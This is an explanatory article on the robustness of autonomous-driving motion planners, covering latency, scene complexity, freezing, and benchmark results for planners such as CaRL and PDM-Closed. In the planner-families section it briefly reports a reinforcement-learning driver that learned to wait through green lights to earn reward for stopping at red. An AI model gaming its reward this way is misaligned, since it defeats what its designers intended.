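# Robustness of autonomous driving planners to scene complexity and sensor errors

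## What a driving planner does and how its robustness is tested

A motion planner is the software in an automated vehicle that turns a description of the road and its traffic into a path and a speed for the next few seconds. It sits between the software that detects other road users and the controls for steering, throttle and brakes. Researchers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle. A scene is a single moment of traffic, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes with a start and an end.

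A robust planner keeps driving well when the street gets crowded, when someone behaves unusually, or when the sensors report an object wrongly. Most tests of this take place in simulation. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) note in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that testers have the least control over what happens on public roads and the most in simulators. Testers need that control to find the conditions in which a planner fails.

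### One planning cycle

A car is travelling down a city street at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a parked van ahead and a cyclist about to pass the van. The car's cameras, and often radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into an object list, which gives the type, position, size, heading and speed of each road user. Prediction software then estimates where each of them will go. In this case, the cyclist will probably swing out around the van.

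The planner generates candidate trajectories. A trajectory is a path with a time attached to every point, so "pass the van now" and "pass the van after the cyclist" can follow the same line on the road but be different trajectories. The planner picks one candidate, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking. The car drives only the first stretch before new sensor data arrive, a fraction of a second later, and the cycle starts again.

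For example, the planner in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes in up to 2 seconds of tracking data on surrounding objects, the ego vehicle's own state, the traffic lights, a detailed map, the speed limits and the route. It outputs a trajectory for the next 8 seconds. The controller that follows the trajectory adds errors. When the researchers ran the recorded human drive through the simulator as the plan, it scored 91.6 out of 100 on hard scenarios with perfect tracking and 86.0 with the simulator's standard controller.

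The cycle also takes time, and the car keeps moving meanwhile. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of it. Half a second passes before the brakes bite, because the system has to detect the pedestrian, plan and build up brake pressure. The car then slows at 6 m/s², which is firm braking. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, it needs

*v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m.

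At 15 m/s, each additional 0.1 s of delay adds 1.5 m to the stopping distance. Speed has a larger effect because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 10 m/s, the same car stops in 13.3 m, about half the distance it needs at 15 m/s.

### Planner families

The oldest approach is to write the rules by hand. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from traffic research, sets a car's speed from the gap to the vehicle in front. PDM-Closed extends IDM. It shifts the centre line of the lane sideways by several amounts and combines each shifted line with several target speeds. It then simulates the resulting trajectories internally, scores them on criteria such as collisions, progress and comfort, and drives the best one. A planner built around this core won the 2023 competition on the nuPlan benchmark.

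Imitation planners learn to copy recorded human driving. PlanTF, the planner of Cheng and colleagues described above, is close to a pure imitation planner. Its transformer network reads the object list and the map and outputs a trajectory, with no rules to correct it afterwards. PLUTO (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) combines imitation with rules. It produces several trajectories, each with a learned confidence. According to *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025), a rule-based module then simulates these trajectories forward, checks comfort, traffic rules and time to collision (the time until two road users would touch if both kept their speed and heading), and combines the result with the confidences.

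Diffusion Planner starts from random noise and removes it step by step until plausible future trajectories remain for the ego vehicle and its nearest neighbours together, so prediction and planning happen in one operation. Zheng, Liang and colleagues designed it to work without rule-based repair, partly because they think such repairs bring back the limits of rules (*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, 2025).

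CaRL (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) is trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error, in a simulator. It is rewarded for the share of the route it completes. A collision ends the attempt, and lesser offences such as speeding reduce the reward while they last. Earlier systems used more complex rewards, which sometimes backfired. One rewarded the car for standing still at a red light, and some trained versions learned to wait through the green for the next red. CaRL is also small and fast. On the same workstation, it takes 14 milliseconds per planning step, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed and 237 for PLUTO. At 15 m/s a car covers 3.6 m in 237 milliseconds, which uses up part of the stopping distance given above.

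These five planners all take an object list as input. In their usual tests the list is correct, or nearly so, unless the tester corrupts it with a perception error model, a statistical model of realistic detection mistakes. End-to-end models such as UniAD go from sensor data to a trajectory without a hand-designed object list in between, so a tester who wants to give them false input has to alter the images.

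### Open loop and closed loop

Open-loop testing compares a plan with a recorded drive without carrying out the plan. In closed-loop testing, the car follows the plan, in a simulator or on a road, and the next plan starts from wherever the car ends up.

Most results in this field come from three benchmarks. nuPlan pairs 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a simulator that starts from recorded moments and runs closed-loop for 15 seconds. NAVSIM takes one recorded moment and one 4-second plan, simulates the plan briefly, and scores it without showing the model any view that results from the plan. CARLA is an open-source simulator with game-engine graphics, in which a planner drives whole routes past scripted hazards and among vehicles that respond to it.

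Planners that do well in open loop often do badly in closed loop. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), which presents nuPlan, reports both scores for simple baselines. An imitation planner called UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop and 0.68 in closed loop, while IDM scored 0.30 in open loop and 0.73 in closed loop. Cheng and colleagues found the same reversal within one design. Their model scored 90.2 in open loop and 56.5 in closed loop when its input included its own past motion. When it was given only its present position and heading, it scored 81.1 and 86.0. This is probably because a network that knows how the car has been moving can match the recording by extending that motion, making little use of information about the road.

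The trap is practical as well. *ContinualDrive* (2026) covers 12 retrained versions of PlanTF. One open-loop error measure rated six of them better than the original, while all four closed-loop measures rated all 12 worse. (Some of the individual drops were too small to separate from chance, though the direction never changed.)

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the disagreement to how the tests are structured. An open-loop test examines only situations that the human driver reached, and the other road users in it do not react to the car. It often penalises sensible plans that differ from the recording. But closed-loop results also depend on the controller and the simulator's physics, so they do not measure the planner alone either.

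Some open-loop measures predict closed-loop performance better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Across seven models, distance from the recorded path had no significant relation to the closed-loop score in CARLA. Across eight, NAVSIM's score, which counts collisions and progress, ranked the models almost as CARLA did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though it put some pairs of models in the opposite order. This evidence is limited because there were only eight models, and they differed in their cameras, networks and training data.

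Closed-loop tests also differ in how the other cars behave. In non-reactive traffic, the other cars replay the recording whatever the ego vehicle does, so if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may hit it. In nuPlan's reactive traffic, the other vehicles follow IDM and keep their distance, while pedestrians and cyclists replay the recording.

Jaeger and colleagues' results on 1,118 nuPlan simulations illustrate how much reactive traffic can affect scores. The recorded human drive scored 93.5 in non-reactive traffic and 80.3 in reactive traffic, because the recording cannot respond to cars that now move differently. PlanTF fell from 84.6 to 76.1 and Diffusion Planner from 89.6 to 82.7, while CaRL and PDM-Closed each lost 0.7 points. PDM-Closed may have benefited from being based on IDM, the same formula that drives the cars around it. Karnchanachari and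 colleagues give this warning about IDM planners in general.

### How a small error grows

An imitation planner learns from situations that human drivers reached. A small error puts the car in a slightly unusual situation, the next plan is a little worse, and the car drifts further from the training data. Researchers call this compounding error.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four end-to-end models on ordinary turns at junctions. In NAVSIM, the models produced successful plans for 86 to 95% of the turns. In closed-loop simulators built from real driving recordings, they passed only 9 to 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for success was more lenient. Inside junctions, the plans of one model, garage, went outside a 1 m corridor around the human driver's path in 2 to 3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions, and in 12% when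 it drove on from its own.

Rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry made the garage model fail 3 of 17 turns that it otherwise passed, and made another model, WA-JEPA, fail 14 of 44. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm changed the outcome in 1 of 176 runs. Geometry explains much of this difference, since a 5 cm offset stays 5 cm, while a car pointing 4° off its line is 70 cm away from it after 10 m. Rotating each of garage's plans to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than a degree, made 7 of 10 failed turns succeed, while rotations of the same size in a random direction made none succeed.

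On straight roads the same models mostly recover, so compounding error does not make every drive fail. Training can also teach recovery. Cheng and colleagues shifted the car away from its recorded position in the training data and kept the human's trajectory as the target. For the version given only the car's position and heading, the shift alone raised the closed-loop score from 71.9 to 74.3. When they also recentred the coordinates on the shifted car, the score rose to 86.0.

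Timing errors can also grow. Wang and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, which they did not measure, in which a car drives slightly too slowly. It loses almost nothing over 4 seconds, but over a whole route it misses a green light, waits out the red, falls behind and runs out of time.

### Robustness as a curve

Robustness is about how a planner's performance varies with difficulty, so a score at one level of difficulty cannot show it. A stress test raises a single source of difficulty in steps and measures performance at each step, which gives a curve of performance against difficulty.

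The stopping example measures difficulty by how close the pedestrian is when stepping out. A planner that brakes after 0.5 seconds always stops in time if the pedestrian is at least 26.25 m away, but not if the pedestrian is closer. With a 0.8-second delay, that minimum distance rises to 30.75 m. Crashes between those two distances count against the slower planner, since a quicker one would have stopped. Below 26.25 m, braking alone cannot prevent a crash at that speed, so every planner fails a test made up of such cases. Li and colleagues call such a failure a false rejection.

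Real curves slope more gently. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added random errors to the acceleration and steering commands in nuPlan at three strengths. At the highest strength, the errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s² in acceleration and 0.3 radians per second in steering rate. The scores below are for non-reactive traffic, and those under noise are averages over three random seeds.

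| Planner | No noise | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 88.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 90.9 | 87.2 | 76.5 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 90.4 | 79.8 | 67.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 63.4 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 83.0 | 68.8 | 52.0 |

PLUTO and PDM-Closed are level without noise and within a point of each other at low noise, but PLUTO is almost nine points behind at high noise. Testing only without noise would not reveal this difference. A planner's score matters as well as how much it falls with noise, because a planner that never moved the car would score the same at every noise level.

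The kerb example also shows why safety and progress need separate curves, since a planner may crash more or drive more slowly as scenes get harder. The car travelling at 10 m/s stops for a pedestrian 14 m away, but its journey takes 50% longer. In 1,182 scenarios from cities outside the planners' training data, Canevaro and colleagues found that PDM-Closed and CaRL each avoided at-fault collisions in 89% of cases, but PDM-Closed made only half the progress of the recorded driver, while CaRL made 83%. Diffusion Planner scored lower than both on each measure, at 79% and 49%.

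Open-loop replay can hide this trade-off. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, two end-to-end planners scored nearly the same overall in closed loop, but one drove more aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions. In replay, the recording determines how far the car travels, so this difference cannot appear.

Li and colleagues tested eight open-source driving systems and found that most of them can pass a hard case and fail a milder version of it. Passing the hardest tests therefore doesn't show that a planner will pass easier ones. Single runs are also unreliable. Gao and colleagues drove each turn in one of their simulators from eight slightly different starts, and most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23 to 41% of turns. Each level of difficulty, including the easy ones, therefore needs its own set of runs.

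## Why more objects make planning harder

Scene complexity is how hard a scene is to drive through, given the number of objects, their possible movements and the room left for the ego vehicle. The number of vehicles alone is a poor measure of it in a stress test on crowding. Twenty cars parked along a wide road barely affect a passing driver, while one cyclist in a narrow lane can force the driver to slow down and stay behind. Some researchers measure complexity by adding up features of the scene, and others count the safe ways through it.

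### Adding up features

Ponn, Breitfuß and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, built a complexity score for motorway driving. They separate complexity from criticality, which is how close a drive came to a crash and can be known only after the drive. One near-crash in their data scored a moderate 0.37 for complexity because the situation was fairly easy, at about 20 km/h with enough room to swerve, and the human had driven badly.

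The formula is

*C* = max over all scenes *i* of (*w*₁*a*₁ᵢ + *w*₂*a*₂ᵢ + … + *w*₁₃*a*₁₃ᵢ).

Each *a* is one of 13 attributes of the scene, scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights *w* sum to 1. The attributes include the number of surrounding vehicles, how predictably they move, the area they hide from view and the actions they leave available to the ego vehicle. Taking the maximum instead of the average ensures that one difficult second still counts in an otherwise quiet scenario.

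The researchers set the weights by asking 25 experts how much each attribute matters and having 20 of them rate videos of 20 scenarios. The two sets of answers differed slightly, so the final weights are a compromise. The number of surrounding vehicles has a weight of only 0.01, so crowding raises the score mainly through other attributes, such as hidden areas and blocked actions.

To test the score, the researchers let a simple automated driver take over from the human in the 650 least complex scenarios, 650 average ones and the 650 most complex. After they excluded runs with crashes that were not its fault, it had crashed in 2 of 645 runs (0.3%), 13 of 595 (2.2%) and 22 of 416 (5.3%), respectively. The crash rate rose with complexity, as expected, but the researchers excluded 234 of the 650 most complex runs because the other traffic did not react to the automated driver.

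The formula also assumes that the attributes do not interact, but on the road they do. A parked van is easy to pass when the opposite lane is empty, and an oncoming car is not a problem when the ego vehicle's own lane is clear, but together they can block the way.

### Counting the ways through

Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the car's position, speed and heading. They work out every position it could reach in the next time step at its limits of steering and acceleration, on a grid with 0.5 m spacing. They delete positions that are off the road or overlap another vehicle, and repeat the step from each one that remains. The number of sequences that survive to the end is the number of safe paths, #*p*. Two of their measures are

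1/#*p*, and the unsafe share = 1 − #*p* / (number of paths that stay on the road, ignoring traffic).

The value of 1/#*p* is 1 when only one safe path remains and approaches 0 when there are many. Another measure is how narrow the safe paths are, since a path with only one possible next position at some instant demands precise steering. The method gives the other vehicles fixed trajectories, so they never make room for the ego vehicle. Another version, in which they do react, was slow and needed too much storage.

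An invented example shows how the two kinds of measure can give conflicting results. In one scene, a car travels at 10 m/s along a wide road past 20 parked cars. In the other, it travels at the same speed in a narrow lane, 15 m behind a cyclist riding at 4 m/s. The weighted sum gives equal weight to the number of objects and the speed of the fastest one, scaled so that 20 objects or 20 m/s counts as 1. For the path count, the car chooses one of five sideways positions and a speed of 10, 7 or 4 m/s, then holds both for 4 seconds.

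| Scene | Weighted sum | Safe trajectories | 1/#*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 parked cars, wide road | 0.50 | 15 of 15 | 0.07 |
| 1 cyclist, narrow lane | 0.125 | 2 of 15 | 0.50 |

The car fits in only one sideways position in the narrow lane. At 10 m/s it would gain 24 m on the cyclist in 4 seconds and hit them, so only the two lower speeds remain. By the weighted sum, the parked cars are four times as complex as the cyclist, but by the path count the cyclist is about seven times as hard.

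Better weights would fix this case, and Ponn and colleagues partly do so by giving the number of vehicles a very low weight. But part of the parked cars' score is justified, because a child could run out from between them. Ponn and colleagues' attribute for hidden areas covers that danger, while the path count has no term for road users nobody has seen yet.

There is little evidence that scene-complexity scores predict the mistakes of modern planners. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) used a complexity formula that grows with the ego vehicle's speed and with the number and closeness of other road users. They combined it with a measure of how often similar scenes occurred in the training data. They then trained a neural planner on nuPlan recordings from Singapore and tested it in Boston. The combined score had a correlation of only about −0.1 with the planner's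 errors, so it accounts for roughly 1% of their variation. This is a weak test of complexity itself, because the score mixes complexity with familiarity and the errors were open-loop distances from the human's path.

### Less room and more possible futures

Extra objects harm planning most directly by taking up space, though the effect is not proportional to their number. *EvoPlan* (2026) simulated a mobile robot crossing a factory floor among 0 to 50 walking people, with the same tasks and software each time. With 10 people, the robot kept about 1 m from everyone and hit nobody. Above about 20 people, on roughly 1,200 m² of floor, its planner could no longer find routes that stayed 1.2 m away from everyone, and collisions began. With 50 people, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. Circles of 1.2 m around 20 people cover only about 7% of that floor, so the crowd blocked the robot's routes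 long before it filled the space. A car on a road has fewer routes and cannot turn on the spot.

A planner also has to allow for what other road users might do. If each can keep going, brake or turn, five road users have 3⁵ = 243 joint futures, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. *Multiple Futures Prediction* (2019) gives the general form, *K*ᴺ for *N* road users with *K* options each. The total grows much faster with the number of road users than with the number of options. With five road users, giving each a fourth option multiplies the total by about 4, while adding five more road users multiplies it by 243.

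Real systems do not list all these futures. *FJMP* (2022) describes earlier predictors for pairs of vehicles that chose among all *K*² combinations, which quickly becomes unworkable with more vehicles. Newer models generate joint futures step by step. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), the model draws a short movement for each road user at each time step, given the scene and everything that all of them did before:

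*p*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₜ | *S*) = product over time steps *t* and road users *m* of *p*(next movement of *m* | all earlier movements, *S*).

One future for eight road users over ten steps then takes 80 draws. A model may also need fewer futures than the formula gives. *Scene Transformer* (2021) reports that a joint model did not need an exponential number of futures to compete with a model that predicts each road user separately. But a small sample of futures usually misses rare combinations. Six randomly drawn futures miss a combination that has a 1% probability about 94% of the time.

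Most combinations are also irrelevant, because most road users never affect the ego vehicle. Scenes in Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, have an average of 12 other road users and at most 41, according to *MAPLE* (2026). Increasing the number of most relevant neighbours that could react during training from none to eight improved the Driving Score (route completion multiplied by a penalty for infractions) by up to 2.6 points. The researchers judged that eight covered most interactions and did not try more.

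Each additional road user also gives the predictor another chance to be wrong. If it is right about each one 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it is right about all of them 77% of the time with five road users and 36% of the time with twenty. These figures exaggerate the problem, because real errors are not independent and a mistake about a car driving away on the other side of the road rarely matters. Predicting each road user separately can also put two cars in the same place at the same time. In *Scene Transformer*, predicting road users jointly produced fewer such overlaps than predicting them separately, but was less accurate about individual road users.

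### Longer computing times

More objects also mean more work in each planning cycle. Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *ADPerf*, timed obstacle detection in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. When they replayed real recordings through Apollo, its lidar detection took approximately

100.8 ms + 0.79 ms × number of detections.

Going from 10 to 50 detections adds an estimated 32 ms, in which a car at 15 m/s travels about half a metre. The estimate is least reliable for crowded scenes, since fewer than 0.3% of the frames had more than 50 detections.

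Lost data are probably a bigger problem than the extra processing time. The lidar delivered a scan every 50 ms, but Apollo needed 116 ms on average to process one, and it skipped 52.7% of the scans in a sample of ten scenes. Pham and colleagues then added copies of real vehicles to the scans, about 3 m from the originals. This slowed CenterPoint, the type of detector that Autoware uses, by 11.5 ms on average and raised its share of dropped frames to 16.25%. PointPillar, the type that Apollo uses, hardly changed, but it was already much slower, so a detector that copes well with extra objects is not necessarily faster.

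*COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023) found that heavy traffic also slows prediction and planning, making Apollo's prediction take 1.5 times as long and its planning 1.8 times as long. Close traffic also leaves less time to respond. In simulation, Liu, Wang and Zhao delayed the car's commands until it crashed. The car could tolerate a delay of 411 ms at 35 km/h with a braking vehicle 10 m ahead, but only 160 ms at 25 km/h with a road user emerging from a hidden spot 3.9 m ahead.

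*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) measured how planning time for autonomous boats changes with traffic. The tests used an open crossing without other obstacles and varied only the number of vessels, from two to five. Computing time grew roughly linearly. With two vessels the planner kept up with its schedule of 10 plans per second, but with five it would have had to slow to fewer than 5 per second.

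Planners that use model predictive control show similar growth, because they solve an optimisation problem in every cycle and each obstacle adds constraints to it. The robot controller in *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation* (2026) has 84 constraints plus 23 for each obstacle or group of obstacles, which makes 176 for four and 452 for sixteen. In tests with sixteen obstacles, grouping neighbouring ones cut the number of constraints by about 45%, but cut the average computing time by only 15 to 24%.

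In *An MPC framework for efficient navigation of mobile robots in cluttered environments* (2025), computing time grew about linearly as the number of obstacles rose from 6 to 15, and stayed well under the 50 ms limit. The paper anticipates problems with 100 or more obstacles and suggests leaving out those the robot cannot reach within its planning horizon. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026), however, reports that obstacle constraints sharply increased the computing time of a nonlinear driving controller, which then often failed to find a solution. A linearised version stayed fast enough.

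Planners that predict how others will respond to the car need additional computation. *INTERACT* (2026) describes one that runs its prediction model ten times for each candidate trajectory to look 5 seconds ahead, which takes most of its computing time. Looking less far ahead reduces this time proportionally but slightly worsens driving performance.

Longer delays harm driving more. *SWIFT* (2026) injected delays into a planner on Bench2Drive, with 660 runs per setting. The Driving Score was 75.6 with a delay of 100 ms, 50.2 with 500 ms and 11.3 with 1,000 ms. The planner also made decisions less often as the delay grew, so the drop reflects both effects. Pham and colleagues measured delays of tens of milliseconds from extra objects, which would matter most in a system already close to its limit.

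Computing time can be a misleading measure of crowding. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) compares a planner's compliance with driving rules to that of recorded human drivers. The planner's shortfall did not grow with traffic density, but using computing time in place of density reversed the trend. A solver can be slow for reasons unrelated to traffic, so its run time partly measures the planner.

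### Freezing

A planner can also fail to find an acceptable plan even when its object list is correct and it has enough time. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem. Above a certain level of complexity, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

Suppose two pedestrians stand on opposite kerbs of a street 8 m wide, and the planner assumes that each could walk out at 1.5 m/s at any moment. After *t* seconds, the strip that is certain to be free is 8 − 3*t* metres wide, so a car 1.9 m wide no longer fits after about 2 seconds. The car can therefore pass from up to 20 m away at 10 m/s, but only from up to 10 m away at 5 m/s. If it has stopped 10 m away and accelerates at 2 m/s², it needs 3.2 seconds to reach the pedestrians, so it has no plan for passing that is certain to be safe. Stopping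 has removed that option even though neither pedestrian has moved. With only one pedestrian, the strip would stay wide enough for about 4 seconds, and the car could pass even from a stop.

This happens because the planner assumes that people move without regard to the car. In practice, most pedestrians wait or adjust, and a planner that predicts this cooperation can find a way through. But relying on that prediction is dangerous if someone doesn't give way.

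A planner also freezes when a safe path exists but is not among its candidates. PDM-Closed normally has only 15 candidates, which combine five target speeds with three sideways shifts of up to 1 m. If none of them is free of infractions, it brakes and stays put, according to *AGENTS-LLM* (2025). The paper widened the shifts to as much as 4 m so that the planner could get around obstacles such as a parked vehicle on its centre line.

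Slow computing can have the same result. Pham and colleagues ran Autoware in a simulator on a 60 m drive with a lane change, which it completed in 30 seconds. After they added four vehicles to the neighbouring lane, the share of frames that took longer than 100 ms to process rose from 13.8% to 23%. The system dropped these frames, and some vehicles went undetected for more than a second, so the tracker lost them. When the system detected them again, it had no history for them, so its predictions were poor and the car kept replanning. Replanning took still more computing time, and the car stopped permanently, although the lane change was safe. This is a single demonstration, but the researchers saw similar outcomes in other scenarios.

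Planners trained by reinforcement learning freeze too, according to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026). Some remedies predict where a crowd is likely to trap the robot and steer it away beforehand, and others change the reward so that the robot moves more boldly. It is hard to tell how far these remedies extend the range of crowds a robot can handle. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds report neither controlled densities nor tests at densities beyond those in training.

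## How current planners perform in dense and unfamiliar traffic

Planners that score about 90 out of 100 on nuPlan do much worse in cities outside their training data. The Shift & Drift benchmark from Canevaro and colleagues tests five planners, without retraining, in traffic that drones filmed in four German cities and San Francisco. These streets have far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's. They also differ in layout and driving habits, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in score comes from crowding.

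### From drone footage to scenarios

The footage comes from the company DeepScenario. In *Highly Accurate and Diverse Traffic Data*, Dhaouadi, Meier and colleagues (2025) counted 177,151 road users in about 15 hours of it, including roughly 140,000 pedestrians but only 13,000 cars. The five sites are a crowded street in Munich's city centre, with cyclists coming from every direction; a parking area in Sindelfingen; a T-junction without traffic lights in Stuttgart; a main road with a 50 km/h limit in Berlin; and a steep junction, also without lights, in San Francisco.

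nuPlan's recordings come from sensors on a car, which cannot detect a pedestrian standing behind a van. A planner that leaves the recorded path may therefore drive through a spot that is empty in the simulator but was occupied in reality. Drone footage shows most of these hidden pedestrians.

The recordings have no ego vehicle, so the researchers had to choose one. They cut the recordings into 18-second windows, with 3 seconds of history and 15 seconds of simulation. Every car that exceeded 1 m/s at some point and never overlapped another road user became the ego vehicle of its own scenario, so one window could yield several scenarios.

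The researchers then replayed the human's drive in each scenario and discarded those in which it caused a collision, left the road or made too little progress. After a visual check, 1,182 scenarios remained: 490 from Sindelfingen, 206 from Stuttgart, 205 from Munich, 180 from San Francisco and 101 from Berlin. Every scenario therefore has at least one safe drive, provided the other road users replay their recorded movements. The researchers also loosened several scoring thresholds for these streets, so the scores are not exactly comparable with nuPlan's.

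### Scores before and after

The table gives results in non-reactive traffic. The last three columns refer to the new cities.

| Planner | nuPlan score | New cities score | No at-fault collision | At least 20% of the human's progress | Average progress relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 96.4 | 90.7 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 89% | 91% | 83% |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 48.1 | 89% | 67% | 50% |
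| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 37.5 | 79% | 63% | 49% |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 36.7 | 89% | 53% | 39% |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 34.0 | 86% | 52% | 36% |

Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation planners tend to fail dangerously, while the rule-based planner fails by being too cautious. The results in the table fit this description of the rule-based planner, PDM-Closed. Among the imitation planners, the description mainly fits Diffusion Planner, which caused a collision in 21% of scenarios, about twice as often as PDM-Closed. The rates for PlanTF (14%) and PLUTO (11%) were much closer to PDM-Closed's.

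All three imitation planners also made less progress than PDM-Closed. nuPlan's score drops to zero if the car makes less than 20% of the human's progress or has a serious collision. PLUTO fell below the progress limit in 47% of scenarios and caused a collision in 11%, so it lost far more points from low progress than from collisions. Diffusion Planner had the highest collision rate of the five planners, but it also failed on progress (37% of scenarios) more often than on collisions.

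Planners both collided and got stuck in individual scenes. In a right turn through a crowd of pedestrians, Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed kept going and collided, PLUTO and CaRL yielded, and PlanTF never started moving. In another scene, Diffusion Planner stood still on an empty road. Most planners got stuck behind parked vehicles, but CaRL passed them using the opposite lane. In one extremely crowded scene, all five planners failed.

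### Is crowding the cause?

Crowding does not seem to have caused most of the drop. Some planners did worst in Munich, the most crowded setting, but others did worst in the parking area (again in non-reactive traffic).

| Planner | Sindelfingen | Munich | Stuttgart | Berlin | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 73.5 | 57.6 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 86.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 27.2 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 54.6 | 77.8 |
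| Diffusion Planner | 49.2 | 21.5 | 31.6 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| PLUTO | 11.9 | 45.6 | 55.4 | 62.0 | 59.5 |
| PlanTF | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 44.1 | 40.3 |

Crowding plausibly explains part of CaRL's low score in Munich, which was at least 15 points below its score at any other site. Diffusion Planner also scored lowest there, but only 5 points below its score on the main road in Berlin. PDM-Closed and PLUTO did far worse in Sindelfingen than in Munich. *DeepUrban* (2026), another benchmark built on DeepScenario's recordings, describes the Munich site as prone to heavy crowds and jaywalking, and the Sindelfingen site as prone to irregular driving. PDM-Closed normally considers only paths within 1 m of a lane's centre line, which probably works badly in a car park.

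CaRL beat PDM-Closed by 24.5 points overall, but most of that lead comes from the parking area, which supplies 41% of the scenarios. Without Sindelfingen, CaRL averaged 71.9 and PDM-Closed 62.8, a lead of about 9 points, and in Munich alone the lead was 0.6 points. These results are good evidence that CaRL copes better than PDM-Closed with unfamiliar places, but weak evidence that it copes better with crowds.

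City layout, driving norms and density all changed together, so the benchmark cannot show how much each contributed to the drop. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge this and leave separating their effects to future work.

Planners' scores also depend on how the other cars behave. In reactive traffic, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0 and PlanTF's from 34.0 to 49.4, although each scenario began with the same road users in the same places. Diffusion Planner's score also rose to 49.4 because it made much more progress, although it collided more often. CaRL's score fell slightly to 70.3, still 7 points above PLUTO's. Pedestrians and cyclists did not react even in this mode. Karnchanachari and colleagues designed nuPlan this way because pedestrians and cyclists are often uncooperative and therefore hard to model.

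### Does CaRL's reward explain its lead?

Canevaro and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for CaRL's results. Jaeger and colleagues designed its training reward so that maximizing it also maximizes the score on the benchmark's metric. CaRL may also have learned to recover from unusual positions through trial and error, and may have benefited from training in both reactive and non-reactive traffic.

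The reward directly encourages progress, and the other planners lost the most points through lack of progress. But PDM-Closed also picks its trajectories by collisions, progress and comfort, and it lost 45 points, so a reward that resembles the score is not enough by itself. The score does not penalise human-like driving as such. The recorded human scored 90.7, so a planner that copied human driving perfectly would have done well.

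The benchmark includes only one reinforcement-learning planner, so its results cannot separate the effects of the reward, the closed-loop training and the flexibility of the network. Jaeger and colleagues had tested CaRL only in the cities where they trained it, so their results do not settle the question either.

### Errors in steering and acceleration

The second track of Shift & Drift adds errors to the car's commands. The random errors described earlier change independently at every time step, so they partly cancel out. The benchmark also has drifting errors, which persist for a while, as the effect of a crosswind or a misaligned wheel would. At each step, the error *x* changes according to

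*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ − *θx*ₖΔ*t* + *σ*√Δ*t* *ε*ₖ,

where Δ*t* is the length of the step, *ε*ₖ is a new random number from a standard normal distribution, *σ* sets the strength and *θ* is 2 per second. The second term pulls the error back towards zero, with a typical fading time of 1/*θ* = 0.5 seconds. Over time, the standard deviation of the error settles at about *σ*/√(2*θ*) = *σ*/2. The random errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, so at the same setting the drifting errors are only about half as large.

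Drifting errors still lowered scores more than random ones. At the highest error strength on nuPlan, the difference was 9 points for PlanTF, 6 for PDM-Closed and 1 for CaRL. It was 10 points for Diffusion Planner, but this figure is uncertain because the planner's results varied widely between random seeds, with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. In one example, drifting errors made Diffusion Planner leave the centre of its lane over several seconds until it crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed centred.

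The next table combines the two tracks. It compares scores without errors to scores with the strongest drifting errors, in non-reactive traffic.

| Planner | nuPlan, no errors | nuPlan, drifting errors | New cities, no errors | New cities, drifting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 68.6 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
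| PLUTO | 92.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 29.8 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 23.1 |

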